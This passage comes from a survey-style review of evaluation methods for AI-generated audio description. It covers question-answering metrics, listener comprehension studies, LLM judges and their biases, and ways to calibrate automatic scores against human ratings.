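1. It deletes the script's descriptions one at a time and records how much each deletion lowers the probability of the model's chosen answer.
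2. It treats the description whose deletion lowers the probability most as the support for that answer.
3. It gives credit if the answer is right and the midpoint of the supporting description is less than 10 seconds from the midpoint of the human description that the question came from.

One question about the *Goblet of Fire* gap is who the swivelling eye lingers on. Both professional scripts contain the answer, Harry. Qwen 3.5's script doesn't, although it has the same ROUGE-L score against the American reference as the British professional script.

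The table gives both scores as percentages. The scripts come from the same test as the earlier CIDEr scores, so the top row is again based on one film, *Priscilla*.

| Script | QEval | QEval-T |
|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 69.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.3 | 16.4 |
| Empty script | 41.4 | 0 |
| Shot-by-Shot | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| DistinctAD | 35.7 | 8.8 |
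| Random descriptions | 34.1 | 2.3 |

On QEval, an empty script scores higher than two real systems and comes within a point of Gemini. QEval-T, which also requires the right timing, removes nearly all the credit for random text, and no system gets a third of the professional's score on it. DistinctAD does poorly on both measures, even though the researchers gave it the exact moments to describe. In the same test, its CIDEr is higher than Qwen's (15.6 against 13.2), but its QEval-T is about half of Qwen's.

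About 88% of the correct answers from the professional's narration also passed the timing test, compared with 39% from Qwen's. Late or early narration explains only part of that difference. Correct guesses by the answering model can also fail the test, because the program must still cite a description as support, and it will often be one from the wrong moment.

SODA-T, another of the paper's measures, has no questions whose answers could be guessed. A program pairs the descriptions in a generated script with those in a human one, keeping both in order and choosing the pairs with the highest METEOR scores. SODA-T is the share of human descriptions whose match is less than 10 seconds away. The professional scored 81.0%, Qwen 38.4%, Gemini 36.0% and random descriptions 27.1%. When Qwen and Gemini received the whole film at once instead of in ten-minute pieces, they scored 26.0% and 27.1%, no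 better than random descriptions. Some of the pairs are probably wrong, because METEOR can miss a paraphrase, but that affects the professional's script too.

A script can also contain too few words for the time it takes up. Professional describers speak at about 200 words a minute, and the prompt asked for about three words a second, or 180 a minute. Gemini wrote only 110 words for each minute it assigned to narration, and Qwen wrote 105. At Gemini's rate, a twelve-second gap holds 22 words, while a professional would speak about 40. Both models came closer to the professional rate on shorter excerpts, averaging under two and a half minutes, where Gemini wrote 157 words a minute and Qwen 183.

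A developer can calculate words per minute without a reference script, and the figure shows both gaps left half empty and descriptions too long for any narrator to finish in time. Raters who hear the descriptions on their own can't detect the second problem. The four blind or low-vision raters in *AD4EDU* mostly preferred longer descriptions than the professional standard allows, but they heard each one separately from the lecture, so the extra words never overlapped with the lecturer's speech.

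### Answers from memory

With an empty script, the model scored 41.4%, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Sterner and colleagues attribute such results to the model's general knowledge and common sense. The model scored lower with random descriptions than with none, perhaps because they pointed it towards wrong options.

The researchers tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the relevant description. They deleted that description from the human script and kept a question only if the model then answered it incorrectly. But names and objects in the rest of the script may have made the wrong options seem more likely. With no text at all, the model could choose the option that was most likely in general. A stricter filter would also drop every question that the model answers correctly from an empty script.

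Until then, QEval is easier to interpret with the empty script as the baseline. By ADQA's formula, Qwen would have closed about 9% of the gap between no narration and professional narration ((43.9 − 41.4)/(69.6 − 41.4)).

ADQA has the same problem. The next table shows how its answering model did on visual questions about the 17 CMD-AD films with two human tracks. The questions came from the first track.

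| Text given to the model | Correct answers | Correct and resting on the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 9.7% |
| Second human track | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Dialogue and second human track | 41.4% | 30.2% |

In the first column, answers are worse with a professional's narration than with no text. Kala and colleagues attribute the drop to having to justify each answer from the text, which discourages guessing. The order in the second column is more sensible, and they use that column as ADQA's accuracy.

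Without any text, the model guessed some answers from common sense, for example that bullies like Biff usually have several companions. It guessed others from knowledge of the film. When asked who mistreats Marty's father at the diner, it identified *Back to the Future* from the question alone and named Biff. This may be why adding the film's title to the questions made almost no difference to the results.

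The rule that answers must rest on the text relies on the answering model's own account of its reasoning, which could be wrong. Eight volunteers from the research group checked 128 credited answers and found that the explanation came from the text in 93.7% of the visual cases and 98.4% of the plot cases, so undeserved credit seems rare. The volunteers didn't check rejected answers, so the study doesn't measure how often the model denied credit that a script deserved.

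Kala and colleagues argue that prior knowledge may inflate the scores but leaves comparisons between systems valid, since the same model answers the questions for all of them. That holds if the knowledge helps every system equally. A script that names the characters might let the model use more of its prior knowledge of a famous film than a script that calls everybody "a man" or "a woman". Testing on recent or unreleased films would reduce this risk until their plots enter the training data of newer models.

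### Questions that bring the reference back

A comprehension test doesn't compare wording, so it avoids premise 3, that shared word sequences measure resemblance. But it can still rely on premise 2, that good scripts resemble each other, through its choice of questions. ADQA's visual questions cover the details that one describer chose to mention. A question written from the Anna reference might ask where she found the letter. The script about her shaking hands and the match doesn't mention the drawer, so it would fail that question, and no question would give it credit for describing her hands.

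As the table shows, only 30.2% of the questions written from one professional's track could be answered from a second professional's track, even with the dialogue to help. On MAD-eval the figure was 59.0%, possibly because its pairs of tracks are more alike. The accuracy ratio corrects for the low ceiling, but a system still scores best by mentioning the same details as the first describer.

Sterner and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only questions that both human scripts can answer. Of 20,829 questions that depended on one particular description, 8,335 (40%) remained. Requiring both scripts to give the information at a similar time left 5,560. These questions concern details that two professionals independently thought worth mentioning, so a system that leaves them out has probably missed something important. However, a system gets no credit for a good detail that only one describer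 mentioned, or that neither did.

Plot questions don't come from an AD track, but the dialogue answers most of them. For the 17 films, the model got 61.9% right from dialogue alone and 73.0% when it also had a human AD track. Narration can therefore raise the score by only about 11 points, and two systems of different quality could easily score similarly.

A third possibility is to write the questions from the picture. *SceneTwin* (Mishra, 2026), a student conference poster, uses a video model to write questions from sampled frames. A separate language model then uses the questions to grade the description without seeing the frames. The final score averages this grade with a measure of how well the text matches the images. Professional descriptions scored higher than weaker ones in all 54 comparisons. However, the test used only 18 clips, and telling a professional description from a deliberately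 poor one is much easier than choosing between two good systems. The questions also depend on what the video model detects in the frames. It may write questions about the furniture and miss the two small figures in the distance that explain why Lisbeth throws her package away.

### Quizzes for blind and low-vision listeners

Neither Kala and colleagues nor Sterner and colleagues tested whether a language model's answers predict those of the people AD is for, but experiments with blind listeners show that a quiz can measure what narration adds. In *Adding Audio Description*, Schmeidler and Kirchner (2001) showed two television science programmes to 111 legally blind adults in the Boston area. Every participant watched one programme with description and one without, with the first programme described in half of the viewing sessions and the second in the other half. The researchers didn't mention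 description until the final interview, to avoid influencing the answers.

People who had heard the added descriptions did significantly better on 14 of the 18 questions about information in those descriptions. The groups differed significantly on only 2 of the 26 questions about the programmes' original narration. The quiz therefore measured the effect of the descriptions rather than a general difference between the groups. People who had heard the descriptions still had an advantage one to two months later for the second programme, which had more description because it had long stretches without speech.

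People without the descriptions also got some answers right. Almost two thirds of the participants had some usable vision, about one in seven had seen each programme before, and others knew some of the science or guessed. Human listeners have prior knowledge too, but the group without description provides a baseline for it, much as dialogue alone does in ADQA.

The experiment compared description with no description, so it doesn't show that a quiz could distinguish between two competent scripts. The same design would work for comparing a human script with a generated one. Evaluations of newer systems have mostly asked blind and low-vision users for their opinions. In *NarrationBot and InfoBot* (2021), 26 participants rated their own comprehension and enjoyment after each video. In *ViDscribe* (2026), eight blind users watched described videos over five days and rated the experience for effectiveness,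 enjoyment and immersion. Self-ratings can overstate comprehension, because someone who has heard that Anna reads the letter may feel sure they understood the scene even if they didn't.

A listener also has to remember what the narrator said, whereas a language model can look back at every word. In *Less is More*, Fresno, Castellà Mate and Soler Vilageliu (2014) found that blind and visually impaired listeners remembered film characters better when the descriptions contained less information and came in short units. Qwen2-VL's long paragraphs did best among the systems on CMD-AD's visual questions, but listeners might retain little of them. A quiz answered by a language model is therefore likely to overrate dense narration unless the researcher limits the narration's length.

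Easy quizzes don't separate good scripts from bad ones, because when nearly everyone gets full marks, a better script can barely raise the score. GPT-4o, for example, did equally well after two very different kinds of research video. In *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling*, an experiment with an audio story, listeners averaged 96.7% on two comprehension questions, but their ratings of how vividly they pictured the story varied widely.

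Harder questions still wouldn't measure enjoyment. In Schmeidler and Kirchner's study, description made the second programme significantly clearer and more informative, but not significantly more enjoyable. That may be partly because many people gave the top rating with or without description. Enjoyment can also depend on the voice, which a test of the script alone can't assess. *The Influence of Narrative Specificity and Voice Quality* (2024) compared 20 non-sighted and 20 sighted listeners and found that hoarse or strained voices made listening more effortful and less enjoyable for the non-sighted group only.

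Style can change the experience even when the events are the same. Yang, Xie and Li (2025), in *The impact of film audio description style on presence*, played visually impaired listeners in China two scenes from *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, with the same synthetic voice reading either a factual British script in translation or an interpretive Chinese one. In the British version, Benjamin sits down by the fire and falls asleep. In the Chinese version, he is waiting there for his sweetheart, who never comes. The Chinese script produced more engagement and a stronger sense of being present in the story. Listeners could answer a quiz question about where Benjamin falls asleep from either script, so the question would not measure this difference. Style may not be the whole cause, because the scripts also differ in content and one is a translation.

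## Ratings by language models and by people

A quiz doesn't measure how clear or pleasant a narration was, so researchers also ask for ratings. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. Its ratings are useful only if they agree with people's ratings of the same kind of text, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how often they do.

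### Setting up a judge

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that an automatic evaluation can use: the context, the criteria, a reference and the text itself. For narration, the context is the source. A judge given only the script can assess its fluency. If the judge also has a reference, it can measure how closely the script resembles it, as the AD metrics based on language models do. To check whether the script is faithful, for example about whether Anna burned the letter, the judge needs the source.

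The judge can score each script separately or choose the better of two. Lan and colleagues consider comparisons more robust, but the order of the two texts can affect the answer. Researchers therefore often ask twice, with the order swapped, and count a tie if the answer changes. For ten systems, scoring each script takes 10 calls to the model per film, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 with both orders.

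The prompt usually contains a rubric, which defines each quality and explains what the scores mean. The table shows a short rubric for narration, with illustrative scores from 1 to 5 for two of the scripts about Anna. The scores are for a three-second gap, enough for about 10 words, in a scene where nobody has named Anna yet.

| Dimension | Question | What the judge needs | "Anna takes the letter from the drawer and reads it" | "She pulls an envelope out of the desk and sets fire to it" |
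|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the source support every statement? | The scene | 1 | 5 |
| Selection | Does the script mention what a listener needs to follow the story? | The scene and the plot | 2 | 5 |
| Timing | Can the narrator finish before the dialogue resumes? | The length of the gap | 5 | 1 |
| Naming | Is it clear who is acting? | The earlier descriptions | 5 | 2 |

Both scripts average 3.25, even though one misleads the listener and the other only needs a name and fewer words. Separate scores show this difference and let a researcher set a minimum for faithfulness, so that good timing can't make up for a false statement.

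Other kinds of narration need to be rated on other dimensions. For film scripts, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) chose dialogue coherence, character consistency and plot plausibility after comparing scripts of very highly and very poorly rated films.

When a language model judge is asked for all the scores at once, its scores for different qualities can be too closely correlated. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found this in preliminary tests for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, so they switched to a separate prompt for each quality and asked each time for a short justification and a supporting excerpt.

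### Audio descriptions rated by models and by people

*How Well Can VLMs Rate Audio Descriptions* (Do, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models, which process images as well as text, with human raters. The study used ten YouTube videos, each one and a half to five minutes long, including film trailers, lessons and a makeup tutorial. Each video had four audio descriptions, one each by a volunteer, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

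The rubric has seven dimensions. Five concern content and come from professional guidelines: accuracy, priorities, appropriate language, consistency and neutrality. The other two, timing and method, concern delivery. Method is whether the narration should fit into a natural pause or the video should stop for it.

Three accessibility experts scored all 40 descriptions from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and the median of their three scores became the reference score. Four other people with some experience of accessibility work then rated the same descriptions, and so did the three models in eight set-ups. A rater got 2 points for matching the reference score, 1 point for being one away from it and 0 otherwise.

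The researchers analysed these points with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Here the raters take the place of the students and the descriptions take the place of the questions. In the simplest version, where an answer is either right or wrong, the probability of a right answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

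Here θ is the rater's ability and b is the difficulty of the description. If the two are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of being right. On a description of difficulty 0, a rater with an ability of 0.78 would be right 69% of the time, and one with an ability of −1.76 would be right 15% of the time. Do and colleagues used an extension with two difficulties per description, one for coming within a point of the experts' rating and one for matching it exactly.

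The table gives the ability estimates, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dimension | Best model set-up | Best person | Average of the 8 set-ups | Average of the 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Priorities | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Appropriate language | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.53 |
| Consistency | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Neutrality | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
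| Method | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Timing | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

A model set-up agreed most with the experts on every dimension except consistency. However, the models had an advantage in this comparison because there were eight set-ups and only four people. One person also lowered the human average by agreeing least with the experts on all seven dimensions. Without that rater, average agreement is higher for the people than for the models on accuracy (0.31 against 0.10) and consistency (0.15 against 0.08).

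The models' high agreement with the experts may also be partly due to generous scoring. With the original prompt, the models gave mostly 4s and 5s, so the researchers wrote a second prompt requiring the strictest professional standards. The strict prompt lowered the models' average ability on all seven dimensions. If the experts also gave mostly high scores, a model could often match them without being able to tell a good description from a mediocre one.

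How well the models judged timing depended on their input. Most set-ups received a text file with the start and end time of every description. Two instead gave Gemini a screen recording with the narration playing over the video, much as the human raters heard it, and these had the lowest timing estimates of any model set-up, −0.90 and −1.05. The models that judged timing well could read the times, so they didn't have to hear whether the narrator was talking over someone.

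The models were weakest at explaining their scores. Gemini and GPT-4o both wrote that some narration could have gone into pauses in the dialogue, but the clips had no such pauses. Qwen described one track as "poorly timed and placed awkwardly" without saying where. A human rater identified a problem that a describer can fix, writing that a description came slightly too early, before the TIE fighter approaches. Do and colleagues therefore suggest using models for a first pass and people for detailed review.

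All three models are now old, and the sample is small. The experts were consultants rather than members of the blind and low-vision audience, although two blind professionals reviewed the rubric.

### A judge that accepts paraphrase

For narrated scientific figures, Mondal and colleagues wrote prompts for a language model judge that avoid the main faults of ROUGE-L. The judge must accept a paraphrase if it keeps the scientific meaning, and must not penalise small changes in order if the explanation still makes sense. It classifies each step of the narration as moving forward, returning to an earlier point or breaking the logical order. Returning earns partial credit, because speakers often do so to clarify something. The narration gets credit for covering a concept only if it explains what the concept does as well as naming it.

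The researchers tested the prompts by giving the same instructions and evidence to a PhD student and five models. The table shows Kendall's τ between each model's judgements and the student's.

| Judge | Order | Faithfulness to the paper | Coverage | Takeaway | Outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
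| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.76 means that the judge and the student put 88% of pairs in the same order. These values are far higher than any of the 72 metrics reached for single stories in HANNA, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. All five judges did worst on outside facts (background knowledge that isn't in the paper) and second worst on the takeaway, which requires recognising both the main conclusion and the reasons for it. The smaller Gemini model beat the larger one on every dimension, so a researcher can't assume that the more expensive judge is better.

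The test measured agreement with only one student, and the researchers don't report how well a second person would have agreed with that student. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because it did best in this test, so its agreement on new narrations may be somewhat lower.

A separate experiment with people partly supports the judge's results. Five PhD students ranked three narrated videos for each of 30 figures. They ranked the narration based on both the paper and the figure first in 74% of cases, the one based on the figure alone in 17% and a summary in 9%. The judge also preferred narration that used the paper, but the two results differ on faithfulness. The students ranked the narration based on the figure alone last for faithfulness, with an average rank of 2.9 out of 3, compared with 1.2 for the one that used the paper. With GPT-5 as the writer, the judge gave the two almost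 equal scores for faithfulness to the paper, 0.80 and 0.83, but very different scores for outside facts, 0.28 and 0.82. The students may have counted both kinds of error as unfaithfulness.

### Preferences that people don't share

Language models used as judges can favour text for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories for 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The people rated the two groups similarly, giving the models' stories significantly higher scores on only two qualities, while Llama gave them significantly higher scores on all 11.

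On six of these, including originality and overall creativity, all the models' stories got 5 out of 5, so the judge's scores could not be used to pick the best one. On the human stories, the judge's scores agreed only weakly with people's. The highest τ was 0.31, for richness of detail, and the τ for surprise was 0.01.

The study had only about two human ratings per story, which limits the strength of any correlation. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the site offered machine translations of the human stories, which may have kept them from noticing differences in style.

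This preference may partly be for predictable text. The same judge's scores for all 11 qualities were negatively correlated with the stories' perplexity under the same model, so stories that the model could predict more easily tended to score higher. Replacing perplexity with an LLM judge may therefore keep some of perplexity's faults. The same preference could also help explain why the judge in the study of research talks rated the authors' own narration lowest.

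*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured a related bias using 9,312 comparisons by models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No model judged its own text, but each judged text by a smaller or larger model from its own family. A family's text got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of the same family than from other judges. Judges assigned a perplexity of about 2 to text from their own family and about 4 to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove predictability is the cause.

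The order of the two texts mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped them, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases, whereas a judge choosing at random would do so only 50% of the time. The judges chose the text shown first 78% of the time. Counting reversals as ties removes this bias but discards more than half of the comparisons. The judges were open models from 2024, however, and current models may be more consistent.

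Length bias is a particular problem for audio description, where extra words may cover the dialogue. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), language models used as judges give longer texts higher scores even when the extra content adds nothing of substance. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that process images are more biased by length than by order. Researchers therefore need a separate word count here too.

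Language models and people tend to agree least on open-ended qualities such as originality. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), LLM judges classed only 3 of 150 creative pieces as creative, and in another test their scores had a correlation of 0.16 with human reviewers' scores. The direction of the error depends on the model and the prompt, since these judges were too harsh and Tutone and colleagues' judge was too generous.

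The newest models do better. *InsightPro* (2026) tested models as judges on 72 research ideas that three experts had scored on six dimensions. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing pairs of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but these figures come from only ten pairs.

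These results weaken the general claim that models can't judge open-ended work, but matching the experts is a weak test when the experts barely agree with each other. Research ideas also differ from narration, which has to fit into a gap and be faithful to a film.

### Calibrating a judge for one task

Because the results vary so much between tasks, a judge's ratings need to be compared with people's ratings separately for each kind of narration. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example from German law, where answers to exam cases are long and graders often disagree. It cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

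The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, an expert's solution and the answer to be graded, but no information about who wrote the answer. It scores the answer on ten dimensions, for a maximum total of 100 points. To check these scores, the researchers chose 45 answers, 15 by people working alone, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Three people graded each answer independently. The correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades was 0.76.

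The paper also tests whether a language model judge could replace one of the human graders. The test leaves out one grader at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that grader's ratings are closer to those of the remaining graders. Two judges from different companies passed this test on the answers written by people.

A test for film narration could follow the same design. The sample should include professional scripts and scripts from every system compared, because a judge may favour one group. The researchers should report how well the judge agrees with people on each dimension, and how well people agree with each other. They should use one part of the sample to choose the judge and another to test it, which Mondal and colleagues did not do.

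### Collecting good human ratings

Calibration is only as good as the human ratings it uses. Do and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings can suffer from inattentive workers, bots and inconsistent answers. Experts are more reliable but scarce, and they may value things that listeners don't. The choice of raters also depends on what is being measured. Usefulness should be rated by the intended audience, but blind listeners may have no way of noticing that a description was false, so faithfulness should be rated by people who can see the film.

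Raters should not know which system wrote a script. For each video, Do and colleagues labelled the four descriptions A to D, and they changed the assignment from video to video so that raters couldn't learn that "B" was usually the volunteer's. They also varied the playing order. A rater who finds it hard to use a scale consistently can instead choose the better of two narrations, as long as the order is random.

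People rating narration should hear it with the film or slides. A rater who sees only the script can't tell whether the narrator talks over an important line or mentions a punch after it has landed. The voice can also affect the ratings, so Do and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues each used a single synthetic voice for all versions. Researchers evaluating the whole product would keep each system's own voice.

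Several people should rate each item so that the researchers can measure agreement. A common measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In part of their study, Awuni and colleagues had two people compare 400 pairs of texts, choosing the better text in each pair or declaring a tie. The two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 35% by chance, so κ is (0.665 − 0.353)/(1 − 0.353), or 0.48, which is only moderate agreement.

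Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless or that the rubric was unclear. In Do and colleagues' study, some raters marked down "looks surprised" as too much interpretation, and others did not. British and American describers differ on the same point. Mondal and colleagues had their raters first practise on other figures and discuss their disagreements, which helps if the researchers want everyone to apply one standard. If listeners have different tastes, an average will hide the difference, so it is better to report the groups separately.

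### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

A researcher who can afford 50 human ratings doesn't have to choose between them and thousands of automatic ones. Prediction-powered estimation uses the human ratings to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score)

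Suppose a language model judge gives 1,000 scripts an average score of 8.9 out of 10. People then rate another 50 scripts, chosen at random from the same system's output. The judge's scores for these 50 are on average 1.2 points higher than the people's, so the corrected estimate is 8.9 − 1.2 = 7.7.

The uncertainty has one part from each sample. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and its errors have one of 1.5, the 95% margin is:

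1.96 × √(1²/1000 + 1.5²/50) ≈ 0.42

Nearly all of the margin of error comes from the 50 human ratings. Having the judge score 10,000 scripts would leave the margin at 0.42, but having people rate 200 would cut it to 0.22. The judge's scores alone would have a margin of only 0.06, but they would center on the wrong value, 8.9. The judge still adds information, because the 50 human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 2, would have a margin of 0.55.

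*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extended the method to comparing two systems and tested it on machine translation. An LLM judge's own 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

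The number of human ratings saved depends on how well the automatic score tracks them. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the differences in the two systems' automatic scores and the differences in their human ratings. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, and one of 0.16 saves less than 3%. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though much less than a modern translation metric. A weak score such as ROUGE-L could therefore help a little here without deciding the result.

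The correction requires the human-rated scripts to be a random sample, and each system needs its own correction if the judge favours some systems over others. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives with small samples, and they offer a permutation test as a safer choice. The correction applies only to averages, so it doesn't show which of the 1,000 scripts the judge overrated. If the human raters overlook false statements, the corrected average won't account for them either.

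### Building an evaluator from feedback

Human ratings can also help decide what to measure. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds an evaluator from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, such as ratings or a thumbs up or down. A language model first proposes criteria and writes judge prompts for them. The program then adds promising metrics from a collection of 48 existing ones, uses regression to find the weighted combination that best predicts the feedback, and writes a report on the result.

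With Qwen3-32B, the combined evaluator had a τ of 0.38 with people's ratings of product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary LLM judge. It also had the highest average τ on the other four tasks, though sometimes by a small margin. With GPT-4o mini, it failed on travel plans, where its τ was −0.03 and the ordinary judge's was 0.20. None of the tasks was narration. Even with a τ of 0.38, the evaluator puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

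The paper also includes two checks that work for any metric, sensitivity and stability. Sensitivity is how often the score falls when someone deliberately makes a text worse, and stability is how little the score changes when someone rewrites the text without changing its quality. ROUGE-L is sensitive to the false script about Anna, but it is very unstable because the true paraphrase lowers the score much more.
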